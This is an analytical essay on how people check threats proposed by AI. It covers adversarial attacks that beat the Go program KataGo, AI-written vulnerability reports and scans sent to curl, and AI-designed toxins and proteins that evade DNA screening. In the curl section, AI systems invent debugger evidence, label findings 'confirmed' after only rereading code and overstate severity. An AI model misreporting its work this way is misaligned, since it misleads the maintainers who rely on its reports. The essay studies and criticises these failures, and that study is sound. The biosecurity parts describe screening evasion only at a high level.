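In December 2022, Wu started including positions from the cyclic attack in KataGo's training. They made up only 0.08% of its training games at first, but by May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against defended versions, and the adversary began winning again with a slightly different ring.

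Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was Wu's, which had continued in the meantime. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third was the vision transformer. They trained new attackers against each defence. The table gives their results and the earlier result from Wang and colleagues for the May 2023 version.

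| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by the ninth attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by a separate attacker | 81% | 512 |
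| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. The other attacks are variations on the ring, and the differences barely matter to a human defender. The defences made attacks harder. For instance, the separate attacker in the sixth row won only 4% of its games once the defender had 4,096 visits. But a human expert could carry out several of the new attacks too.

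Each row is a claim that some attack beats one particular defence. Together the rows suggest that a new attack can beat any fixed defence of this type (the weaker ∀*d* ∃*a* claim), but they establish this only for the few defences that people tried. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any single attack took little computation once they had it, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program fully. Finding those attacks would take much more computation. In their nine rounds, it took 18 times as much as the defence.

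The nine rounds also showed how a failure to find an attack can mislead. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did rather badly against the versions of KataGo they were training to beat, so someone who stopped there might have concluded that the defence was working. The ninth attacker trained for longer and could beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck.

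Some alternatives have done better without solving the problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid of the two types of network, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust but still vulnerable. They also hoped that training a program against a population of opponents, instead of only itself, would help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared such methods in another two-player game and found that they can help, but a newly trained attacker still won more than half its games against the programs from every method. *GARIP* (2026) uses the same kind of test in Connect Four, Othello, Animal Shogi and Hex, where a failed attack again shows only that the search found no weakness.

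### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players could recognise the cyclic attack with knowledge they already had. A threat that depended on something only the AI system had learned would be harder to check. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied whether people can learn such things from AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself.

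The researchers defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that they could represent as a list of numbers, **v**, in AlphaZero's neural network. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in some position with a worse line it had considered. If **z**⁺ₜ and **z**⁻ₜ are the network's activity at step *t* of the better and the worse line, they looked for the **v** with the smallest total size (the sum of its absolute values) that satisfied

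**v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ for every step *t*.

The concept had to be at least as present throughout the better line of play as in the worse one. Reversing this condition captured things that AlphaZero avoided.

They then filtered the concepts in two stages. For each concept, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the moves in positions illustrating it. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second stage removed 27.1% of the rest because they weren't distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human ones, which left fewer than two in 100 of the original concepts.

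The study showed people only concepts that another program could learn from examples, so it can't establish that people could learn whatever a superhuman player knows. The filter also doesn't show that people can't learn 98% of what AlphaZero knows, because many of the rejected concepts were probably familiar already or useful in only one position.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen later.

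All four players improved. Three went from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lessons and 47% afterward. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. With so few players and puzzles, differences in puzzle difficulty could have affected the scores, and the lessons may have encouraged the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general.

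I expect most chess players to learn less than world champions did, and even the champions missed more than half the puzzles after their lessons.

The score also measures agreement with AlphaZero, since a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players appreciated the ideas once they saw them, and one called a solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". That fits the view that recognising a good idea is easier than finding it. But the players had good reason to trust AlphaZero, unlike chess players whose advisers may be deceiving them. The study also didn't measure how often the players would have accepted a bad idea from AlphaZero.

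### What makes Go easy to check

Go has fixed rules that settle who won. Even the dispute over the passing trick was about which scoring rules to use, and anyone could work out the result under either set. There are no such rules for deciding whether an AI system has destabilised a government.

The researchers also had access to the target itself, because KataGo's developer publishes its current and earlier networks. They could freeze a copy and play against it for as long as they liked. Training against a similar program is less useful. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine, who understood the idea behind the attack, won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. An attack that people can understand may therefore transfer more easily from a replica to the real target, which matters for hazards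 where people can test only a replica.

Finally, a game of Go is easy to repeat, and nobody gets hurt if KataGo loses. Wang and colleagues could play 1,000 games and report a win rate to within a percentage point or so. A hospital might manage one exercise a year in which staff cut the mains power and watch the generator and pumps, and it may replace the controller before the next one.

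## AI-written reports of software flaws

Volunteers at the curl project have found it exhausting to check AI-written reports of security flaws. The work should be easy if Christiano is right that people can easily verify a flaw once someone has pointed it out. Most software is also nearly as convenient to test as KataGo, where people could check the attack by playing against it. Anyone can download a program whose source code is public, run it as often as they like and crash it without hurting anybody.

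curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its developers estimate that it runs in about 30 billion places, including phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, regularly publishes figures on the security reports people send him. His team sorts them into three groups. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use to do harm, and each one gets a number in CVE, a public catalogue of such flaws. A *bug* is a mistake in the program that poses no real security threat. The rest of the reports describe nothing wrong at all. Some reports come with a *reproducer*, a program or set of commands that triggers the flaw, which is the witness in this case.

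### Reports of flaws that did not exist

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which paid people from roughly $500 for reporting a minor vulnerability to almost $5,000 for a serious one. It received 477 reports over the next five and a half years, according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*. About 15.4% described vulnerabilities, 19.4% described other bugs, and 65.3% described neither. The bad reports usually did little harm, because the team could dismiss most of them within minutes.

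A promising report took much longer to check. Team members read the code and the relevant internet standards, ran the reproducer and questioned the sender. If they accepted the report, they worked out a first patch with the sender, partly to make sure they had understood the problem (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*).

AI systems made bad reports look promising. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg noted in January 2024 that a well-written bad report takes longer to discard. In one of his examples, from autumn 2023, curl was a day away from publishing the details of a serious vulnerability when someone reported that the code changes were already on the internet. That report is now first on Stenberg's public list of "AI slop", his name for baseless AI-generated reports.

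Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that by early July 2025 only about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, and he classed about 20% as AI slop. The slop can't explain the whole fall, because without it the genuine share would still have been only about 6%. Stenberg also complained of worthless reports that looked human-written, though he suspected that AI had written many of those too.

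Three or four people each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. At a confirmation rate of 5%, the team had to check 20 reports to find one vulnerability, which took between 30 and 240 hours. Some members of the team had only three hours a week for curl, and a single bad report could use up all three. The senders did almost no work. In RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, Stenberg describes people passing on whatever an AI system produced without checking it.

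False reports like these take more work to refute than to write, partly because refuting one means showing that no input triggers the flaw. Suppose someone spends a minute generating a report that a function in curl copies text into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the text's length. One overlong input would prove the report true, but to show that it is false, a maintainer has to trace every route by which text can reach the function and find the length check on each one.

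A false report takes much less work to deal with if it includes a reproducer. The maintainer runs it, sees that nothing happens, and asks the sender for one that works. One failed run doesn't prove the flaw is absent, since some flaws appear only on certain operating systems or with certain settings, but the sender now has to do the next piece of work.

The sender has to supply a program, however, not a description of what happened when someone supposedly ran it. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for a talk, debunks one AI-written report that appeared to contain good evidence. The report included a session from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs, and the contents of the processor's registers at the moment of a crash. The crash had never happened, the evidence was invented, and the function identified as the cause did not exist.

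Stenberg considered ways to penalize people who sent bad reports. One was to charge a fee and refund it if the report was sound, but he thought that would be hostile in an open project, and curl had no means of handling the money. HackerOne, the website where people submitted the reports, lowers the reputation of users who send bad ones, but they can open new accounts. In the end he removed the reward, closing the bounty on 31 January 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) describes this as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

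### Better reports, and many more of them

curl also left HackerOne for a few weeks. When it returned in March, the worthless reports had largely stopped. The confirmation rate was back at 15–16%, slightly above its level before AI-written reports became common, as Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Almost every report now involved AI, and more of the remainder described real bugs.

Stenberg has good evidence that better tools were the main reason curl's reports improved. Asked on social media what he had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, answered that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In fact, curl had just stopped paying bounties, so people who hoped for easy money had lost their reason to write. But he told Elektroniktidningen, in *New problem*, that countless other projects, many of which didn't use HackerOne, had seen the same change. When he asked around informally,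 people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, agreed. curl's decision about its own bounty can't have improved the reports those projects received.

The number of reports also rose. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg reported more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In mid-2025 the team received about two reports a week and 5% were genuine, so it had to reject about 1.9 a week. At seven reports a week, with 15.5% confirmed, it had to reject about 5.9. The number of reports that were not vulnerabilities had therefore tripled, even though the confirmation rate had tripled too.

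Each report probably also took longer to assess. Stenberg writes in his slides that each issue takes "hours to days" and that better reports take more time. The team can no longer dismiss two-thirds of the reports in a few minutes, because most describe a real problem in the code. Different people also run the same tools and report the same flaw. Stenberg's wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours.

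In June Stenberg announced that curl would not handle vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers who pay for support, according to the Russian news site OpenNET. But in October about ten new reports a day arrived over a weekend and the following days, according to his weekly letter of 24 October 2026.

Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report minor flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers more time to exploit those flaws. He is less worried that somebody will mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and report it publicly, because it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem.

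A reproducer used to be difficult to build, but now takes "a prompt or two", as Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026). A project could therefore ignore any report without one, and honest reporters would lose little time. It would miss some real flaws that are hard to trigger on demand, but far fewer than it would have in 2023.

### Two scans of curl

Most of these reports came from people who had chosen what to send. Two scans by Anthropic's systems show more clearly what AI proposes when it examines the whole program.

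The first used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic initially gave only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. Someone with access ran it on curl's code and sent the results to Stenberg in May 2026. The results listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that curl's team spent several hours on them and accepted one, a minor flaw. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms about shortcomings that curl's documentation already described.

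According to the scan report's method note, the AI system reinspected the source code before recording each candidate flaw. "Confirmed" therefore meant that the same system that proposed the flaw had reread the code and had not rejected it. Rereading the code can't reveal that curl's developers know about a behaviour and warn programmers about it in the manual. The scan did better on ordinary bugs, listing about twenty with hardly any false alarms.

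For the second scan, curl signed up for OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for finding flaws in important open-source programs. On 5 November, an automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities, most with very long explanations, and came with files containing reproducers. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team judged five to be vulnerabilities, all minor, 36 to be just bugs, three not to be bugs at all, and one to be completely wrong.

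The last of these described curl's correct behaviour as a flaw and recommended replacing it with an inferior method, which would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Anyone who applied this fix without checking it would have made curl less secure, whereas people sometimes assume that acting on a false warning wastes only a little effort.

The table compares the scans with curl's ordinary reports.

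| Reports or findings | Vulnerabilities | Other real bugs | Checks per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 477 reports in the first five and a half years of the bounty | 15.4% | 19.4% | 6.5 |
| Reports in the first half of 2025 | about 5% | not published | 20 |
| Reports in 2026, before the second scan | 15–16% (April) | about 43% | 6 to 7 |
| Mythos scan, 5 findings | 20% | 20% | 5 |
| OSS Scanner, 45 findings | 11.1% | 80% | 9 |

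The figure for the Mythos scan is based on five findings, so one more acceptance would have doubled it. The confirmation rate for OSS Scanner also depends on what curl's team counts as a vulnerability. The team had grown tired of reports of trivial flaws and raised its standard, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

Of the same 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to something wrong with the code, compared with about 35% of reports in the years before AI. Only five pointed to a flaw that an attacker could use to do harm. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Human experts using AI may have the same trouble. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and listed 22 issues. In his weekly letter of 12 June, Stenberg wrote that the team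 was treating one of them as a vulnerability.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has published much larger figures. Under Project Glasswing, it and about 50 partner organisations use Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before attackers do. Anthropic has also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in May, reports its progress on them.

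| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities flagged by Mythos Preview | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of these, assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Assessed and found to be real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Assessed and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |

Six outside security firms did most of the assessing, and Anthropic did a small part. The reviewer reproduces the flaw, then rates its severity from scratch. If the flaw is real, the reviewer or Anthropic checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report to the maintainers.

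These rates are far better than curl's. A reviewer has to check only about 1.6 findings for each serious flaw. But the figures come from Anthropic, which makes the model and doesn't explain how it chose the 1,752 findings from the 6,202. If it chose at random, the rates should hold for the rest. The rates for the rest will be lower if reviewers began with the clearest cases or with projects whose code they could easily run, and higher if they began with the doubtful cases.

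Anthropic estimates that the scans have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, assuming the confirmation rates hold. Reviewers had confirmed only 1,094 of those. If the 4,450 findings not yet reviewed were confirmed at half the rate, the total would be about 2,500, which would still be a large number of serious flaws to find in a few months.

The sample also can't show how often Mythos Preview underrates a flaw. Reviewers looked only at findings it had rated high or critical, so almost any correction had to be downward. Nearly 17,000 findings had lower ratings, and some of them may be serious.

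The result at curl was much worse. If each of the five "confirmed" findings had independently had a 90.6% chance of acceptance, the chance of curl's team accepting at most one would have been less than 1 in 2,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation. curl is an unusually hard target, because other AI tools had already prompted between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. The judges at curl were also its maintainers, who knew what the documentation allowed, while most of Anthropic's were outside firms. And the 90.6% applies only to findings that the model had rated as serious.

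Stenberg concluded from the scan that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", since other tools had found more in curl. He allowed that it might do better on other software, and it apparently did at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version of Firefox with an earlier model. The developers were judging their own code, but the number of findings they rejected is not given.

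Progress after assessment was slow. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. The 530 include 175 that nobody had vetted, which Anthropic passed on because the maintainers had asked for direct reports. Anthropic says the number of patches is small partly because many of the flaws were still within the usual 90 days that maintainers get before publication, and because some patches appear without any announcement. But it also reports that some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time.

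Glasswing is a success if the only requirement is that checking a flaw takes less work than finding it. But an AI system can now find flaws with so little effort that checking and repair have become the slow steps, and finding a flaw protects nobody until it is repaired. Attackers can run similar tools, and they don't have to write a report, agree on a severity rating or repair anything.

### Whether a flaw is real and how serious it is

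In both the curl and the Glasswing figures, some of the real findings were less serious than the AI system had claimed. A flaw that curl repaired in October 2026 helps explain why. Luna Tong, a researcher at Anthropic, found it with OSS Scanner. Stenberg's *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) describes how the flaw works.

1. A program uses curl to upload a file to a server that an attacker controls.
2. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and then cancels the transfer.
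3. curl cleans up and releases the memory it had used for the transfer, but by mistake keeps a pointer to it, meaning a record of where that memory was.
4. While shutting down, curl downloads more data from the server, which can land in the same memory.
5. curl follows the old pointer, finds what it takes to be the location of one of its own functions, and runs whatever the attacker has arranged instead.

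The report came with a Docker image, a package containing the software and settings needed to repeat the attack. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours.

To judge how serious the flaw was, Stenberg's team had to consider conditions outside the package. The victim must upload about 135 kilobytes to a malicious server whose security certificate passes curl's checks. The attacker must know the type of processor and predict how curl will arrange its memory, which varies with the version of Linux and the program using curl. Only about 23 bytes of the attacker's data fit in the crucial place. The team judged that most attempts would only crash the program, and rated the flaw "high" instead of "critical".

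Judging a flaw's severity means judging how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. A reproducer isn't enough for that, since it shows only that the attack works in one setup, which may be the only setup where it works. The curl team can't easily survey the others, because most people who build curl into their products never tell the project. Stenberg thinks working out the severity is at least as hard as establishing that there is a security problem.

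Experts often disagree about how serious a flaw is. People who report flaws normally rate them several degrees more severe than curl's team does. In December 2024, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 20 December, the US government's cybersecurity agency rated a curl flaw critical, at 9.1 on a standard ten-point scale, although the project had rated it low. An expert can also change his mind within a day. In his letter of 18 April 2026, Stenberg mentions a flaw that he had confirmed as a vulnerability on Friday and then reclassified as just a bug.

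AI systems make the line between bug and vulnerability harder to draw, because they try combinations that no person would. curl has so many options that these systems can always produce another strange sequence in which something unexpected happens. The reproducer works, but no real program would call curl that way. Stenberg has said that he aims to reject more of these reports because the behaviour doesn't hurt any users. Someone who disagrees can appeal, since the CVE programme allows another body to catalogue a vulnerability that a project refuses to accept, which gives some protection against false rejections.

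### Known kinds of flaw

In June 2026 the curl project fixed 18 flaws, the oldest of which dated from March 2001. Because of that flaw, a program that switched to a different security certificate could keep using a connection it had opened with the old one, and so might get access under the wrong identity. SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug* credits AISLE, a company that searches code with AI, with finding that flaw and five of the others. Thousands of people had worked on curl or studied its code in those 25 years, so AI can propose real threats that people have missed.

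However, it hadn't proposed any new sort of threat. Stenberg wrote in May that AI tools find "the usual and established kind of errors", but more of them. Mozilla had reached a similar view of Firefox. In a comment under *High-Quality Chaos*, a reader quoted the company as saying it had seen no bugs that "an elite human researcher" couldn't have found.

Stenberg's later posts give no reason to revise his remark. The June flaws were of familiar types, such as connections reused under the wrong identity and memory released twice. The serious one in October was a *use-after-free*, in which a program uses memory it has already released, and he calls it a classic problem. By mid-November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and he doesn't describe one of a new kind in his posts from October and November. The pattern may differ in other projects.

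Maintainers might see only familiar kinds of flaw because they dismiss the unfamiliar ones, as Wentworth would predict. A reproducer makes dismissal less likely, but an unfamiliar flaw reported without one could still be overlooked among the long, tedious reports.

As with KataGo, people apparently knew enough to recognise these flaws but missed them because there was too much to search. curl has 176,000 lines of code, and nobody can consider every way they interact. The curl project hasn't yet had to check a threat that depends on something people don't know, so its record is weak evidence about such threats.

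The scans also do not show that few flaws remain. The Mozilla passage that the reader quoted goes on to predict that developers can finally find all the defects in their software, but another reader replied that programmers keep adding new ones. A thorough scan can also overlook an old flaw, as curl's case suggests. The Mythos report of May 2026 listed the code for HTTP/2, the protocol involved in the October flaw, among the parts it had covered, and recorded "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found". According to the Czech news site Root.cz, the October flaw affected every version of curl from 8.12.0 to 8.22.0. That range includes the releases just before and just after the scan, so the flaw was almost certainly in the code that Mythos examined.

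## Biological threats that cannot safely be tested in full

curl's maintainers could run a reproducer and see for themselves whether the program crashed. Nobody can do the same with a proposed poison or germ without first making it, and then the witness is itself the danger. Researchers therefore turn to *proxy tests*, which test something that stands in for the threat, such as a computer model of a molecule or a harmless protein in place of a toxic one.

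A proxy test is only as good as the proxy's resemblance to the real threat, and the checker has to judge that resemblance without seeing it. Researchers have had to do this for toxic molecules, redesigned proteins and a type of bacterium that doesn't exist yet.

### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that looks for new drugs, to speak about how someone might misuse its software. To find out, Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, had the software look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules,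 some of which scored as more toxic than a notorious nerve agent.

The 40,000 molecules that Urbina and his colleagues reported in 2022 are unconfirmed threats. One computer model proposed them, another predicted how toxic they would be, and nobody made any of them. The researchers wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line, and decided not to narrow the list down, even by computer. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were right to stop once they had shown a potential threat.

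The known weapons on the list are some evidence that the predictions were sensible, because the researchers hadn't given the software the nerve agent's exact structure. But a model that does well on molecules resembling familiar poisons may do worse on unfamiliar ones, and the search would also have favoured any molecule whose toxicity the model overestimated.

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the molecules the software considers is extremely toxic, and that the predictor accepts 90% of those, along with one in 1,000 of the others. Only about 8% of the accepted molecules would then be extremely toxic. I invented these rates, and nobody could measure the real ones for new molecules without making some of them. Still, 8% of 40,000 is more than 3,000, so the researchers' warning could be right even if most individual predictions were wrong. According to a later review, *Drugging the Undruggable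 in Oncology*, the study showed how easily people can redirect such software and how many candidates it then produces, but not that any of the new molecules is toxic.

A toxic molecule is also far from being a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought regulating the software could be premature until someone showed that it would readily help develop weapons. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University suggested that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the process. The study can't settle this because it didn't test the molecules or anyone's ability to use them.

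### Proteins that screening software missed

Microsoft researchers later found a biological threat that people could test directly, though only in part. Companies that make DNA to order commonly screen orders for the instructions for a toxin or part of a dangerous virus. The usual software compares each order with known sequences of concern. According to *Beyond sequence similarity*, this rules out only those sequences and their close variants. Like the tables in AI companies' safety frameworks, such software misses dangers that resemble nothing on its list.

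In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that AI protein-design tools could rewrite a known toxin so that DNA suppliers' screening software no longer recognised it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tried it with two DNA suppliers, whose software failed to detect the redesigned versions. A person thought of the threat and AI supplied the examples, so the episode is better evidence that AI can fill in the details of threats people suspect than that it can propose threats they would have missed.

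The two men then organised a larger study, published in *Science* in October 2025. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), the team used three AI design models to produce 76,080 variants of 72 natural proteins of concern, mostly toxins, and sent them to four developers of screening software.

Before the repair, some of the tools could not reliably detect the variants. Microsoft's summary of *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reports that thousands went undetected, while AIChE counts hundreds of "potentially dangerous" ones, so the two may be counting different sets. After the repair, the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that seemed more likely to work, according to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier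 report by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues on the same study.

A variant is a threat only if the screening software misses it and the protein does what the original does.

The researchers checked the first claim directly. Screening software reads a sequence as text, so they could submit a variant and see whether the software flagged it, without anyone making the protein. They could test the repair the same way, but only on the variants they had, so the tests could not show that it would catch every variant. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said the improvements were effective in the cases tested but did not solve the problem in general.

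The researchers checked the second claim only indirectly. They used another AI program to predict the shape each variant would fold into, then used these predictions to estimate which variants were more likely to work. Shape is a reasonable proxy because a protein's function depends heavily on it, but two proteins can have similar overall shapes and still differ at the one spot critical to their function.

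The 97% also depends on this proxy, because it covers only the variants that the computer measures rated likelier to work. If those measures wrongly rejected some working variants, the figure doesn't show how many of those the repaired software would catch.

### A laboratory test with harmless proteins

Making toxins to check the second claim was out of the question, so Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used harmless proteins in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. They found that variants produced by AI tools could have the right predicted shape without keeping the original protein's activity. The earlier test, based on predicted shape, could therefore have passed inactive variants. They concluded that the tools could not yet reliably rewrite a given protein so that it both kept its activity and evaded detection. The preprint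 limits this conclusion to design models in common use in early 2024.

A variant is a threat only if the software misses it and it also works. The more a variant differs from the original, the more likely the software is to miss it, but the less likely the variant is to work. Someone who checks the two claims separately can therefore badly overestimate the threat, as in this invented example of 1,000 variants.

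| Group | Variants | Share that work | Share missed | Work and are missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly changed | 500 | 80% | 1% | 4 |
| Heavily changed | 500 | 2% | 40% | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 41% | 20.5% | 8 |

The last column assumes that, within each group, working variants are as likely to be missed as the rest. If the checker multiplied the two overall shares, she would get about 8.4%, or 84 dangerous variants, when the real number is 8. Her estimate would be about ten times too high even if she had measured both shares perfectly.

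The laboratory result is reassuring but not conclusive. Toxins might tolerate redesign better or worse than the harmless proteins did, which would be hard to find out without working on toxins. An unreliable method can also succeed occasionally, and one success is enough to prove an existence claim. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, treat the result as added reassurance about current tools. They expect screening by resemblance to become less effective as design tools improve, and want software that predicts what a sequence does. They say no such software is ready for use. Its developers will have to work out how well it predicts the behaviour of dangerous proteins that they can't make.

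Ikonomova and colleagues report that testing designs even by proxy takes significant time, technical skill and resources. An AI system can generate tens of thousands of variants, but a laboratory has to make and measure each one it wants to test. In this case, checking is harder than proposing, which is a disadvantage for AI-assisted foresight.

Secrecy also makes checking harder. Curl's maintainers can publish a flaw once they have fixed it, so anyone can study it. The Microsoft team placed its more sensitive data with a neutral body, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, and researchers must apply to see it. This seems sensible, since the data might help someone make a toxin, but fewer people can then look for mistakes.

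The developers did not need to wait before repairing their software. They knew that it missed the variants, they could improve it within months, and a working variant could have done great harm. When a precaution takes this little effort, it can be worth taking based on the first claim alone.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

For mirror bacteria, there was nothing like the screening software to test. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Existing life can't evolve into one, and no laboratory can build one yet.

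In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that a mirror bacterium could spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought the ability to build one was probably at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody do so. Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, explained the central idea in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* by comparing the molecules to gloves. A left glove doesn't fit a right hand, and an immune system that recognises bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules may not recognise reversed ones.

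The authors argued step by step from things people can observe. The decisive test would have been to build the bacterium and watch what happened, but that would have caused the disaster they wanted to prevent.

| Step in the warning | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Immune systems would respond weakly | In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut up for the immune system to inspect, and don't reliably lead to antibodies |
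| The bacteria would get into the body | Ordinary bacteria regularly cross the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them |
| Natural enemies would not control them | The viruses that infect bacteria, and many of the predators that eat them, depend on molecules of the usual handedness |
| They would spread widely | Some common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and invasive species with few predators can spread fast |

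The first row contains the closest thing to a direct test, but it tested only single molecules. A protein doesn't multiply, and an animal may have defences that work on a whole bacterium but not on one of its proteins. The other rows rely on how ordinary organisms behave. The authors also acknowledged a weakness in their scenario, that mirror bacteria would be worse at using food that has a handedness, but judged that this might not be enough to stop the bacteria.

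The steps are not independent either. Reversed handedness is supposed to protect against both the immune system and predators, so if biologists have overestimated how much handedness matters, several steps could fail together. If they are right, the scenario is more likely than it would seem to someone who treated the steps as independent.

### Who checked the warning

The article has 38 authors in nine countries and came with a 300-page technical report, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute. The authors include specialists in immunology, plant disease, ecology and evolution, as well as people who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. Most of them at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk.

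People giving up a goal of their own because of a danger is some evidence that the danger is real. But the authors both proposed the idea and checked it, and a scientist who examined it and remained unconvinced would presumably not have signed. The signatures therefore can't show what share of experts would agree.

The idea had been around for a long time. In *Opening remarks* at a workshop on mirror biology, Smith (2025) quoted a 1992 letter to *Science*, according to which mirror life "would have built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life", and a similar remark in *Wired* in 2010. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation nevertheless awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, for work whose stated aim was to design, build and safely deploy mirror cells. Smith dates the working group on the risks to 2024, and its article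 came out that December. Experts therefore needed about a year to assess the danger once they had organised themselves, but they only did so 32 years after the letter to *Science*.

Official bodies responded fairly quickly. In January 2025, the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress, described substantial technical barriers to creating mirror life. The US National Academies held a workshop that September and published its proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Unlike the Academies' consensus reports, workshop proceedings don't give an agreed finding. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, written for the research organisation RAND by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), recommends starting on legislation and treaties now because they take a long time. It also advises policymakers not to expect too much from countermeasures.

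These assessments have ties to the original warning. The National Academies held their workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, where Smith, one of the warning's 38 authors, works. Matthew Nicotra co-wrote both the RAND report and the *Science* article. Such ties are natural in a tiny field, but three documents with shared authors or sponsors are weaker evidence than three separate investigations.

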